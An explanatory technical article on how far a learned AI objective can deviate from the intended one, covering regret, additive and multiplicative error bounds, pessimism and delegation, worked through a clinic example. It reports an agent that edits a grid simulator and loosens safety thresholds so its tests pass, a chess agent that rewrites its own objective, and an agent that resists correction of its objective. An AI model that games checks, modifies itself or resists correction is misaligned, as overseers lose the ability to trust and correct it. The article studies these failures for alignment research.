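# Measuring how far a learned AI objective may deviate from the intended one

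## What it means for a learned objective to fall short

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by optimisation, in which a training process adjusts the system until it scores well on a mathematical function. Engineers may write that function by hand, or a second model may learn it from human judgements. Either way, the function is a proxy for what the designers want, and the two seldom match exactly. AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the field's central problem as this gap between the true objective and the proxy.

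The intended objective, U, is the function that scores outcomes as the designers want them scored. The learned objective, Û (read "U-hat"), is the function that training produces and that the system then optimises. Nobody can write U down in full. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, and gives the example of a utility company whose coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. The company rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise its score but also increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

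### Four plans for a clinic

As a smaller example, suppose a clinic lets an AI system choose among four schedules. The numbers below are invented. The intended value of each schedule is the number of points the clinic's managers would give it if they could judge it perfectly.

| Plan | Intended value U | Learned value Û | Error (Û − U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 96 | −4 |
| B | 94 | 98 | +4 |
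| C (current practice) | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| D | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The system picks B, which has the highest learned value. The managers would have picked A. Regret is the intended value of the best available choice minus the intended value of the choice made, so here it is 100 − 94 = 6. The learned values affect regret only by determining the choice, so if B's learned value had been 300 instead of 98, regret would still be 6.

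A real scheduling system would not choose once and stop. It would assign a nurse, see who turns up, move an appointment and carry on. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through rewards, has a vocabulary for this. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Each step brings a reward, and the return of a policy is the total reward that one expects it to collect:

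J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E means "expected value of", and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With one step a day and γ = 0.9, ten points tomorrow count as 9 today, and fifteen points in a week count as about 7.2. With γ = 0.99, those fifteen points count as about 14, so the later reward is worth more. Two objectives can therefore have identical rewards but different best policies if their discount rates differ.

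Regret is defined the same way for policies as for plans. It is the highest intended return any policy could reach, minus the intended return of the policy the system follows. Each plan in the table can stand for a whole policy, and each value for that policy's return.

### Distance is one thing, loss another

We can measure the distance between U and Û by comparing them directly, plan by plan. We can also measure the loss, which is how much the clinic gives up, as measured by U, when a system acts on Û. In the table, the largest gap between the two columns is 4, and the loss is 6.

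The largest gap can be large even when regret is zero. If Û is half the intended value for every plan, the plans score 50, 47, 30 and 10. The largest gap is 50, but the system still picks A, so regret is zero. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this point more generally about straight-line distance between reward functions. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks policies, but can move it arbitrarily far from the original. The opposite failure is worse, with two reward functions that are almost identical by distance but rank policies in exactly opposite orders. Scaling a reward function down until all its values are tiny, then pairing it with a copy whose sign is flipped, produces this failure.

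*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) accordingly defines alignment by loss. Under this definition, a policy is aligned, up to some allowance, if its value in every state is within that allowance of the best achievable value, as measured by the human's reward function. Plan B passes with an allowance of 6 and fails with 5. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same best policy, so a difference between a robot's reward function and the human's does not by itself show misalignment.

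Measuring loss alone, without distance, is not enough, because loss depends on the available options as well as on the objective. If plan A is removed from the clinic's list, the system still picks B, which is now the right answer, so regret is zero. If B is removed instead, the system picks A, and regret is again zero. The errors in Û are unchanged in both cases. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states in which the learned function gets the best state right but swaps the other two. In testing, the agent goes to the best state and looks flawless. If that state becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to the worst one.

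Skalse's essay *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats several questions separately: how similar two objectives must be before it is acceptable to maximise one in place of the other, how to measure the difference between them, and whether the intended reward falls smoothly or sharply as that difference grows. A bound on loss answers the last question and makes the distance worth computing.

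### Where the deviation comes from

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) attribute the gap between learned and intended objectives to two failures. The trained model does not satisfy the objective its developers specified, and that objective does not match what they meant. They argue that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their name for the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its specified objective, is almost surely false in practice.

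Their argument uses a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory. Let L be the model's loss over all the situations it will meet after deployment, where lower is better. (This is the training objective's own penalty, and it should not be confused with the clinic's loss by U.) Let "ideal" be the best function of any kind, "best in class" the best one that the chosen model architecture can represent, and "best fit" the one in that class which does best on the training data. Then

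L(trained) − L(ideal) = [L(trained) − L(best fit)] + [L(best fit) − L(best in class)] + [L(best in class) − L(ideal)]

The brackets are, from left to right, the optimisation error, the estimation error and the approximation error.

Suppose the clinic trains Û on managers' ratings of past weeks. If the model can only add up points for separate features, it cannot represent that an evening session is worth having only when a second nurse is on duty, which is approximation error. If the ratings cover two hundred weeks and none of them had a flu outbreak, the data misrepresent the weeks to come, which gives estimation error. If the engineers stop training before the model fits the ratings as well as it could, they add optimisation error. These three errors vanish only with, respectively, an infinitely large model, infinitely many independent samples and unlimited computing power, none of which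 is attainable.

Maier and colleagues describe all three terms as nonnegative, but one can be negative. The model that best fits the training data may not be the best on new data, so a model that fits the training data less closely can do better after deployment. Engineers often stop training early for this reason. The total still cannot fall below zero, so the conclusion holds.

Misspecification is a further source of error. The managers' ratings may reflect waiting times but not how exhausted the staff are, in which case a model that fits the ratings perfectly has still learned the wrong objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that such a failure can persist with no estimation or optimisation error. Their example is a driving system that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road people drift a little to the left or right, and the model's loss rises slightly whenever its predictions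 do not spread in quite the same way. These small losses add up because wide roads are common. Giving even odds to hitting or avoiding a rare hazard adds very little to the average loss, because the hazard is rare. A model that improves on wide roads and gets worse at hazards can therefore have a lower training loss and be a catastrophically worse driver.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to fine-tune language models, errors enter at two stages. First, a reward model learns from people's choices between answers, with the shortcomings described above. Then the language model trains against the reward model and falls short of that objective too. The regret of 6 in the clinic example covers only the errors in Û, because it assumes that the system finds the plan with the highest learned value. Researchers usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy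 on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues object to this method, partly because a bad result does not reveal which of the two stages failed.

It is hard to dispute that some deviation will always remain, but this is a weak claim. An image classifier violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption whether it mislabels one picture in ten million or half of them. Maier and colleagues want to establish a stronger conclusion, that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can characterise the deviation in advance. This depends on how errors behave under heavy optimisation, where, as they acknowledge, the theorems they rely on cover specific families of probability distributions. Marklund and colleagues, who also worry about catastrophe, judged in March 2026 that most examples of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in the objective) in the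 earlier literature were benign. Designers can usually patch an objective once they have seen it fail, but they cannot list every possible failure beforehand.

Maier and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's choices systematically violate the consistency conditions that a utility function requires. If the clinic's managers have no coherent ranking of the plans, the U column does not exist and regret cannot be computed. Any measure of regret therefore has to assume that U exists, at least for the choices in question.

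### Is a regret of 6 a lot?

How serious a regret of six points is depends on what the points measure. Six points might mean that six patients wait one more day, or that one patient gets a cancer diagnosis too late. If the managers had scored the plans out of 1,000 instead of 100, the same choice would have a regret of 60.

A regret of 6 is easier to interpret when compared with something, but the interpretation depends on the comparison. Skalse and colleagues relate regret to the range between the best and the worst achievable return. For the clinic that range is 100 − 20 = 80, so the system gave up 7.5% of it. Current practice was worth 60, so the best plan offered an improvement of 40 points, and the system delivered 34 of them, or 85%. If current practice had instead been worth 97, because the clinic already ran something close to plan A, regret would still be 6, but the system would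 have made the clinic worse by 3 points.

Marklund and colleagues judge outcomes from such a starting point. In the grid example, their baseline is the value of running the grid under current human-managed practices. They count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold, which is set at or below that baseline. For the clinic, the threshold could be no higher than 60. Plan B is far above it, but plan D might well be below it.

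A total score can also hide how a plan performs on each requirement. Plan B's 94 points might combine very short waiting times with emergency cover that no doctor would accept, and a single regret of 6 would not reveal that trade. To deal with this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give every requirement its own acceptable-loss threshold. In the pass-or-fail version of their objective, further improvement on a requirement that the system already meets gets no credit, so shorter queues could not make up for unacceptable emergency cover.

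### What a good measure would do

A measure of deviation would be useful to the person who has to approve the system if it bounded the loss, ignored changes that alter no decision, was possible to estimate, and supported a limit that person could defend.

A measure bounds the loss if a small reading guarantees a small regret. The simplest example is additive error, the largest absolute gap ε between learned and intended values, which caps regret at 2ε, or 8 points in the clinic. Skalse and colleagues also ask for the converse, that a large reading should mean a substantial loss is possible. Otherwise people get warnings about harmless differences and learn to ignore the measure.

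A measure should ignore changes that alter no decision. For example, the halved values of 50, 47, 30 and 10 lead to the same choice as U from any selection of the four plans, so a measured gap of 50 reflects a difference in scale.

Regret is hard to estimate. Calculating a regret of 6 requires knowing that plan A is worth 100, and a clinic that knew every value of U would not need Û. Gleave and colleagues concede that comparison with the true reward function is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They want a distance that takes little computation to approximate and does not vary much with the choice of situations used to compute it. Brown and colleagues accept that any practical test will make mistakes, and they set upper limits on the probability that a misaligned agent passes and the probability that an aligned one fails.

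Gleave and colleagues do not include a defensible limit in their list of desired properties, which is understandable because setting one is only partly a mathematical matter. Someone at the clinic has to explain to patients and staff why a regret of 6 was acceptable and 9 would not have been, and "our metric is below 0.1" will not persuade them. The formal work mostly leaves the limit unspecified. Brown and colleagues take the allowance as given, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do the same with their thresholds, and Marklund and colleagues allow any safety threshold within an interval.

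## Additive error and the loss it permits

Over all the outcomes x that the system could choose, the additive error is

ε = max |Û(x) − U(x)|

Regret is at most 2ε if the system picks the option with the highest learned value. Real systems often pick an option whose learned value is lower than that by some amount δ, and regret is then at most 2ε + δ. In the clinic, where ε is 4 points, this limit is 8 + δ points.

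### Proof of the bound

Call the best plan by intended value a, and the plan that the system picks b.

1. No learned value is off by more than ε, so Û(a) is at least U(a) − ε.
2. The system's pick is within δ of the highest learned value, so Û(b) is at least Û(a) − δ, and therefore at least U(a) − ε − δ.
3. Û may put b too high, but by no more than ε, so U(b) is at least Û(b) − ε, and therefore at least U(a) − 2ε − δ.

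Regret is U(a) − U(b), which step 3 caps at 2ε + δ.

The clinic's system does find the highest learned value, so δ is 0, the bound is 8 and the actual regret is 6. To see where the other two points went, split regret into three differences:

U(a) − U(b) = [U(a) − Û(a)] + [Û(a) − Û(b)] + [Û(b) − U(b)]

For plans A and B, the regret is 4 − 2 + 4 = 6. The errors add up to 8, the most the bound allows, but Û scores B 2 points higher than A, which reduces the regret by 2. If B were worth 92 and Û scored both plans 96, the system might still pick B, and the regret would be the full 8. If the system instead stopped searching at plan C, δ would be 98 − 61 = 37, the bound would be 45 and the regret would be 40.

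The proof works for any number of options. Removing plans cannot raise ε, so a clinic that has established ε = 4 for its full list knows that regret will stay within 8 if it removes some of them. If it adds plans, regret may exceed 8, because Û may be off by more than 4 on the new ones.

### Rewards collected over time

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much utility a system can lose by repeating a small mistake each time it acts. In their model, each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, so with a discount rate of γ the highest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

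Here ε bounds the error in the utility of a single step, so over a whole run the learned return of any policy differs from its intended return by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). If we treat each policy as one option with an error of at most that size, the three steps above give a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If the system's policy falls short of the best policy for Û by δ, the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ.

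No smaller bound would hold in every case. Tětek and colleagues show this with an environment with two actions. The intended utility is 1 for the first and 1 − 2ε for the second, while the learned utility Û is 1 − ε for both, so the system may take the worse action every time. It then loses 2ε at each step and 2ε/(1 − γ) in total.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 2, which is 2% of the highest conceivable return of 100. This proportion doesn't depend on the discount rate. With γ = 0.999, the loss can reach 20 out of 1,000. But few environments let a system earn full utility at every step. Suppose the better action is worth 0.02 per step, the worse one is worth nothing, and Û gives both 0.01. The best attainable return is now 2, and a system with the same ε may collect none of it. Tětek and colleagues say that losses need to be compared with a maximum, either the conceivable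 one or the one attainable in the scenario at hand. Only the second comparison would reveal this failure.

Random errors need not cancel out over many steps, because the system chooses its actions after the errors are in place and tends to choose those whose utility the errors overstate. Tětek and colleagues consider learned utilities that are randomly ε too high or ε too low, cut off at 0 and 1. In an environment where the true utilities of the two actions differ by 2ε, the learned utilities tie a quarter of the time, and the expected loss by the paper's calculation is ε/(2(1 − γ)), or 0.5 in the numerical example. The theorem is worded as if this held for random errors generally, but the argument covers only this one environment.

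*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) studies systems that estimate the long-run value of each state and then take whichever action looks best. If the state values are off by at most ε and the rewards by at most α, the loss is at most (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). When the state values are exact, the bound becomes 2α/(1 − γ), the same as the bound for a wrong objective.

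Singh and Yee also warn that a small discounted loss can hide a complete failure. For example, when a task's only aim is to reach a goal worth 1 point, 50 steps away, with γ = 0.9, reaching the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start. A policy that never reaches it therefore has a regret of only about 0.005.

### When the system can modify itself

So far the system's way of choosing has stayed fixed, but a capable enough system might rewrite its own code or objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its objective with one that gives everything the maximum score. An agent that scores the future by the objective it will hold then makes the replacement. An agent that foresees the consequences and scores them by its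 current objective does not, because its later self would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfect optimiser of this second kind makes only harmless modifications.

Tětek and colleagues drop the assumption of perfection, and their result depends on what is imperfect. They measure the loss from step t onwards, without discounting it for earlier steps.

- If the objective is wrong but the optimisation is perfect, the loss from any step onwards is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
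- If the objective is right but the optimisation falls short by up to δ in total return, the expected loss from step t onwards can grow to the smaller of δ/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

A perfect optimiser of Û never switches to a policy that scores lower on Û, so its error stays the same. The imperfect optimiser is allowed an error of up to δ, measured from the start. Because of discounting, a loss of size L that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × L of that error. The system can therefore accept ever larger losses, provided they come late enough. The table uses γ = 0.99, with ε = 0.01 for the wrong objective and δ = 2 for the imperfect optimiser, so that both begin with the same worst case.

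| Step | Largest loss from here on, wrong objective | Largest expected loss from here on, imperfect optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 201 | 2 | 14.9 |
| 301 | 2 | 40.8 |
| 391 | 2 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues construct a system that decays in almost this way, handing over to a successor policy at every step. With these numbers, the first 390 policies take the good action and all later ones take a worthless action forever. Measured from step 1, the loss from this collapse is slightly less than 2 points, so the system was within its allowance when it started.

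This is a worst case, and it rests on strong assumptions. The system can make any modification at any step, and no human can correct it. Its utility and beliefs do not depend on modifications as such, discounting is exponential, and the time horizon is infinite. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such system would decay. They also point out that anyone who does care that little about the distant future has lost only δ. The result should worry people who added a discount rate to make the computation manageable but care about step 391 as much as step 1.

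Self-modification is less essential to the decay than the contrast suggests. A fixed policy that prescribes 390 good steps followed by bad ones would pass the same test at the start. The contrast holds only if a system that cannot modify itself stays within δ of the best in every situation it reaches. Tětek and colleagues informally describe their imperfect optimisers that way, but their theorem on self-modification requires them to be within δ of the best only at the start.

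A wrong objective is also a problem when it is stable. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that protects its current objective will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in it, so the constant 2 in the table may be permanent.

### Overrating does more damage than underrating

The proof of the 2ε + δ bound used the error at two options only, and in one direction at each. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (2018), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, builds on this. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it.) The post replaces the limit on all errors with two weaker conditions:

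- Û does not underrate the return of some good policy by more than ε.
- Û does not overrate the return of the policy that the system ends up following by more than ε.

If a system optimises Û to within δ, these two are enough to keep its return within 2ε + δ of the good policy's. The learned value of any other policy can be very wrong, as long as the system doesn't pick that policy. If Û valued the clinic's plan D at −1,000 points, the additive error would rise to 1,020 and the two-sided bound to 2,040, but the system would still pick B, with a regret of 6.

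In a more extreme example from *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, only position 1 on a line carries a reward, worth 1 point. A learned function that puts the whole reward at position 0.999 misplaces it by only 0.001, but sends the system to a position with no reward. A second learned function gives 0.999 points at position 1, 0.001 points at position 0.999 and minus 10 points at position 2. Its additive error is 10, yet the system goes to position 1 and loses no reward.

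The good policy in the first condition can be a known one, such as what people do now, even if it is not the best. The conditions then guarantee that the system will not do much worse than people. For the clinic, current practice (plan C) is worth 60 and Û gives it 61, so Û does not underrate it. The plan the system picked is worth 94, though Û gives it 98. The post sketches a training procedure along these lines, which fits Û to human behaviour without underrating that behaviour, lets a system optimise Û, lowers the value Û gives to whatever the system does, and repeats. The author calls this a very flawed proposal, meant only to show how one might use the bounds.

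The trouble with the second condition is that nobody knows in advance which policy the system will follow. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, deal with this by covering every option. With a* for the best option, their bound for a system that fully optimises Û is

regret ≤ min over x of [U(a*) − Û(x)] + max over x of [Û(x) − U(x)]

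The first term is small if there is at least one good option that Û doesn't underrate by much, but the second is small only if Û overrates no option by much. In the clinic example, the first term is 100 − 98 = 2 and the second is 4, so their sum equals the actual regret of 6.

A clinic could keep the first term small by collecting good data on one sound schedule, but keeping the second small requires some knowledge of every schedule, including thousands that no manager would consider. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and few good ones, and that the data cover only a small share of them. A system that does not adjust its estimates for uncertainty will then overrate some bad policies and probably pick one.

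This is the case for pessimism, which means lowering the learned value of whatever the data leave uncertain. Suppose the clinic subtracts 10 points from any schedule unlike those it has already run, which applies to B but not A. B drops to 88 and the system picks A. Too much pessimism can increase regret. If A and B are both unfamiliar and lose 40 points each, A falls to 56 and B to 58, so the system picks current practice, at 61, and regret rises from 6 to 40.

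Buckman and colleagues tested the idea on systems that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, in a small grid world and four simple video games. In the games, systems that took the record at face value did well when it contained varied behaviour, but badly when it came from a near-optimal player, because such a record contains little information about the alternatives. Pessimistic systems mostly coped with both. In the game Freeway, however, they barely improved on imitation, while the face-value system came close to the optimum for some of the records. No principled way of computing a neural network's uncertainty existed, so the pessimistic systems in these games used a crude penalty on any departure from the recorded behaviour. Buckman and colleagues show that a system with such a penalty can miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

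In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) make the reward model itself pessimistic. The usual defence against reward hacking is to penalise the language model for moving away from the data. Xu and colleagues trained a summarisation model without this penalty. They report that it moved far from the data and still performed well, though they tested it on only one standard dataset.

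### Can anyone know ε?

Commenting on the Alignment Forum post, abramdemski objected that a uniform bound is very unrealistic in many cases. A learned objective may be accurate on average over the plans people would consider, but enormously wrong in a few cases where the system fools the measurement entirely. A maximiser may well seek out those cases. The agent that edits the grid simulator is an example. Its tests pass whatever the code does, so the error is about as large as the scale allows and 2ε guarantees nothing. The commenter thought that low average error would be better suited to quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the top one. A second commenter added that the result assumes a correct model of the environment and no adversarial pressure.

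The objection also applies to measurement. If the managers check a thousand schedules and find no error above 4 points, they have learned a lot about ordinary schedules but little about the worst one. The post's second condition is easier to test, because the managers can examine the one plan the system proposes before they adopt it. This test works only as long as the plan cannot fool the managers too.

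Singh and Yee faced a similar difficulty, since nobody can compute the error in a state's value without knowing the true optimal value. They could replace this error with a quantity computed from how much the estimates change between rounds of updating. That quantity relies on the rewards being right, so it cannot reveal an error in the objective. A system's estimates can agree perfectly with Û while Û is far from U. A good fit to human judgements does not guarantee that Û is close to U either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, counts the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe among the most important open problems in the statistical foundations of RLHF.

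## Multiplicative error and the loss it permits

An error of 4 points is minor for a schedule worth 100 points and serious for one worth 5. Multiplicative error reflects this by dividing each learned value by the intended one. Suppose that no outcome has a negative intended value, and that two positive numbers l and u satisfy

l·U(x) ≤ Û(x) ≤ u·U(x) for every outcome x.

The multiplicative error is the range from l to u, with l as large and u as small as the condition allows. A system that picks the outcome with the highest learned value always achieves at least l/u times the highest possible intended value.

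### Why the system keeps at least l/u

Call the best outcome a and the system's pick b, as before.

1. The learned value of a is at least l times its intended value, so Û(a) ≥ l·U(a).
2. The system preferred b, so Û(b) ≥ Û(a) ≥ l·U(a).
3. The learned value of b is at most u times its intended value, so U(b) ≥ Û(b)/u ≥ (l/u)·U(a).

If the system's search finds an option with only a fraction c of the highest learned value, the guarantee falls from l/u to c·l/u. Even with a perfect search, l and u alone can't guarantee more than l/u, because two options worth 1 and l/u could both have a learned value of l, and the system might choose the worse one.

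| Plan | Intended value U | Learned value Û | Ratio Û/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 96 | 0.96 |
| B | 94 | 98 | 1.043 |
| C | 60 | 61 | 1.017 |
| D | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

For the clinic, l is 0.90 and u is about 1.043, which guarantees 86% of the best value. The system gets 94%, because it picks B. Most of the difference comes from plan D, which determines l but does not affect the choice. The proof uses the lower limit only at A and the upper limit only at B. Those two ratios alone would guarantee 0.96/1.043, or 92%.

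The same argument works for costs. A coreset is a small weighted sample used in place of a large data set. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) uses a definition under which the cost estimated from the sample is within a relative error ε of the true cost for every candidate solution. The solution with the lowest estimated cost then has a true cost of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the true minimum. The guarantee covers only the cost, so the chosen solution may be quite different from the best one.

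Halving all the clinic's learned values halves both l and u, so l/u stays at 86%. *Birkhoff's version of Hilbert's metric and its applications in analysis* (Lemmens and Nussbaum, 2013) surveys Hilbert's metric, a distance that is also unaffected by such scaling. For two positive functions, it equals log(u/l), which is zero only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the total error of successive approximations is at most the sum of their individual errors. Suppose managers' ratings approximate U, a reward model approximates the ratings, and a cheaper model approximates the reward model. If each stage has an l/u of 95%, the whole chain has an l/u of at least 0.95³, or about 86%.

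### The same ratio for a whole run

Additive errors of ε per step can add up to a loss of 2ε/(1 − γ) over a run. Ratios do not accumulate in this way. If the learned reward at every step is between l and u times the intended reward, we can multiply each step's inequality by its discount factor, add them up and take expected values. For every policy π, this gives

l·J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) ≤ u·J(π),

where Ĵ is the return computed from learned rewards. A system that finds the best policy for Û therefore gets at least l/u of the best attainable return, however long the run. With l = 0.9 and u = 1.1, the share is 82%. The loss in points still grows with the return, so 18% of a return of 20 is ten times as much as 18% of a return of 2.

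This follows from a general result that Lemmens and Nussbaum present: a linear operation that maps non-negative functions to non-negative functions never increases Hilbert's metric. Birkhoff's theorem, which they also cover, shows that it can shrink the distance. Suppose every policy spends some time in every state, and the ratio of discounted time spent in any two states differs by at most a factor of 4 between any two policies. The theorem then implies that log(u/l) falls to at most a third of its original value, which raises the guarantee from 82% to about 94%. Few real tasks meet these conditions, because a policy can usually avoid some states.

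A ratio also reveals failures that a small additive error can hide. In the earlier example, Û gave 0.01 both to an action worth 0.02 and to one worth 0. The ratios are 0.5 and infinity, so no finite u exists and there is no guarantee.

### Worthless outcomes must score exactly zero

If U(x) = 0, both bounds are zero, so Û(x) must be zero, and if U(x) is positive, Û(x) must be positive. Multiplicative error therefore allows Û to be wrong, even by a very large factor, about how much something is worth, but not about whether it is worth anything. Lemmens and Nussbaum set Hilbert's metric to infinity when two functions are zero in different places.

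Suppose the clinic's system could fill the calendar with appointments for patients who do not exist. The managers would give this plan 0 points. If Û assigns it 1 point, the additive error stays at 4, but the multiplicative guarantee no longer holds. If Û assigns it 99 points, the system picks it and the clinic gets nothing. The multiplicative condition rules out both cases, although only the second is harmful.

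This requirement is hard for a learned model to meet. Ordinary training does not make a neural network output exactly zero for every worthless outcome, and reward hacking often consists of finding worthless outcomes with high scores. As with additive error, it is enough, and more realistic, to limit how far Û underrates one good option and how far it overrates the option the system actually picks. A worthless plan that scores 1 point then does no damage, because the system never picks it.

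### Negative values and small optima

For an outcome worth −10, limits of 0.9 and 1.1 would require Û to be at least −9 and at most −11, which is impossible. If all outcomes are losses, we can apply the limits to the size of each loss, and the system's pick then loses at most u/l times the minimum. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who offers choices to an agent with different preferences. Its proofs of ratio guarantees also require the principal's utilities to be non-negative. The agent's utilities may be negative, because only their order affects what he picks.

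Multiplicative error is harder to handle when gains are mixed with losses. Suppose plan X brings 100 points of benefit and 95 of harm, a net value of 5, while plan Y brings 100 of benefit and 105 of harm, a net value of −5. A learned objective that gets each benefit and each harm right to within 5% may score X as 95 − 99.75 = −4.75 and Y as 105 − 99.75 = 5.25, so the system picks Y, the harmful plan. The same can happen over a long run in which some steps bring rewards and others penalties. Adding a constant to make every value positive would restore the condition, but it would also change the ratios between values.

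Ratios are also difficult to use near zero. If the best plan is worth half a point, a 10% error is a twentieth of a point, and few managers could rate schedules that precisely. For costs, the problem arises when the best solution is perfect, because its cost is zero. *On the Sparsifiability of Correlation Clustering* (2026) studies how to group items so that similar ones end up together and dissimilar ones apart, where the cost is the total weight of the pairs grouped wrongly. The paper uses an additive guarantee for its coreset, on the grounds that a relative one needs every grouping to have a positive cost. Strictly, the inequalities with l and u can hold at zero cost, but only if the estimated cost is also exactly zero.

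### Adding some slack to the ratio

A mixed guarantee combines the two kinds of error. It allows a ratio and, on top of it, a slack of s points:

l·U(x) − s ≤ Û(x) ≤ u·U(x) + s

The three steps of the proof now give

U(b) ≥ (l/u)·U(a) − 2s/u.

When s = 0, this reduces to the l/u guarantee, and when l = u = 1, it reduces to the additive bound of 2s. A worthless outcome may now have a learned value of up to s points, and Û may be zero for an outcome worth up to s/l points.

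Plan D is worth 20 points and has a learned value of 18, so two points of slack cover its error and it no longer lowers l. The limits become l = 0.98 and u = 1.021, and the clinic's guaranteed value rises from 86 points to 92.

Combining an imperfect search with an additive error often gives a guarantee with both a multiplicative and an additive term. In the setting of *On the Sparsifiability of Correlation Clustering*, suppose each grouping's cost on the sample is within εW of its true cost, where W is the total weight of all pairs. If the search finds a grouping whose cost on the sample is at most α times the lowest possible there, its true cost is at most α·OPT + (α + 1)εW, where OPT is the lowest possible true cost. With α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is twice the lowest cost plus 3% of the total weight. Even if a perfect grouping exists, so that OPT is zero, the bound still allows a cost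 of 3% of the total weight.

Additive slack does little harm if it is a small fraction of the lowest cost. *Nearly Optimal Strong Coresets for ℓp Subspace Approximation* (2026) analyses a procedure that shrinks a data set over T rounds. Each round may change a solution's cost by a factor of 1 ± θ, plus or minus slack of θ times the lowest cost. No solution costs less than the lowest cost, so this slack is at most a fraction θ of the solution's own cost. The paper proves that, if Tθ is small enough, the T rounds together change the cost by a factor of 1 ± CTθ for some constant C, with no additive term.

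For values that a system maximises, this works only partly. A worthless plan can have positive slack, so its ratio may still be infinite. But if the slack is θ times the best value, the plan the system picks is still guaranteed to achieve at least (l − 2θ)/u of that value.

### Small stakes and large stakes

Suppose the clinic measured its errors on the four plans and assumes the same limits hold for two other decisions. The best wording for a reminder message is worth 3 points, and the best design for a regional screening programme is worth 10,000. No option has a negative value.

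| Value of the best option | Largest loss, additive (ε = 4) | Largest loss, multiplicative (l/u = 0.863) | Largest loss, mixed (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (everything) | 0.4 | 3 (everything) |
| 100 | 8 | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1,367 | 408 |

The additive limit is useless for the reminder message, since it permits a loss of 8 points when only 3 are at stake. It is excellent for the screening programme, where 8 points is 0.08% of the total. The multiplicative limit preserves 86% of the value in both cases, but losing 14% of a screening programme's value might mean missing a great many cancers. The two limits permit the same loss when the best option is worth about 59 points. The multiplicative limit is stricter below that value and looser above it.

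Neither limit is likely to carry over from one decision to another. An additive error of 4 on a scale of 10,000 requires a model to be accurate to within 0.04%, which is unlikely for a model trained on ordinary schedules. *New Frameworks for Offline and Streaming Coreset Constructions* (2016) addresses a similar problem in estimating average distances from a uniform random sample. The additive error there depends on the largest distance in the data, which can be arbitrarily large. The paper replaces it with an error proportional to the average distance, which requires a different way of sampling. For the reminder message, however, the multiplicative limit is the one that requires implausible precision.

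### Delegating a search to a misaligned agent

So far the system has carried out its own choice, but a person who can veto that choice may do better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that preferring to delegate every possible decision to an agent requires close agreement with it, while limited delegation can tolerate more misalignment. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a principal can gain by restricting what she accepts.

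In the model, a principal relies on an agent to search through up to n options, as when a company hires a recruiter. One option appears in each round, drawn independently from a distribution that both sides know. The agent must propose it or discard it for good before he sees the next. The search ends with his first proposal, which the principal accepts or rejects. If she rejects it, both get nothing. She can control the agent only by committing in advance to the probability with which she will accept each option in each round. The benchmark is what she could expect if she searched round by round herself.

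An option has utility a for the agent and b for the principal. Their misalignment β is the smallest number, at least 1, such that

(1/β)·(a/a′) ≤ b/b′ ≤ β·(a/a′)

for any two options, where a′ and b′ are the utilities of the second option. Rescaling either side's utilities leaves β unchanged. In the notation used above, β equals u/l, so for the clinic it would be about 1.16. The journal version, *Delegated online search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2024), notes that if b is within a factor δ of a for every single option, then β is at most δ².

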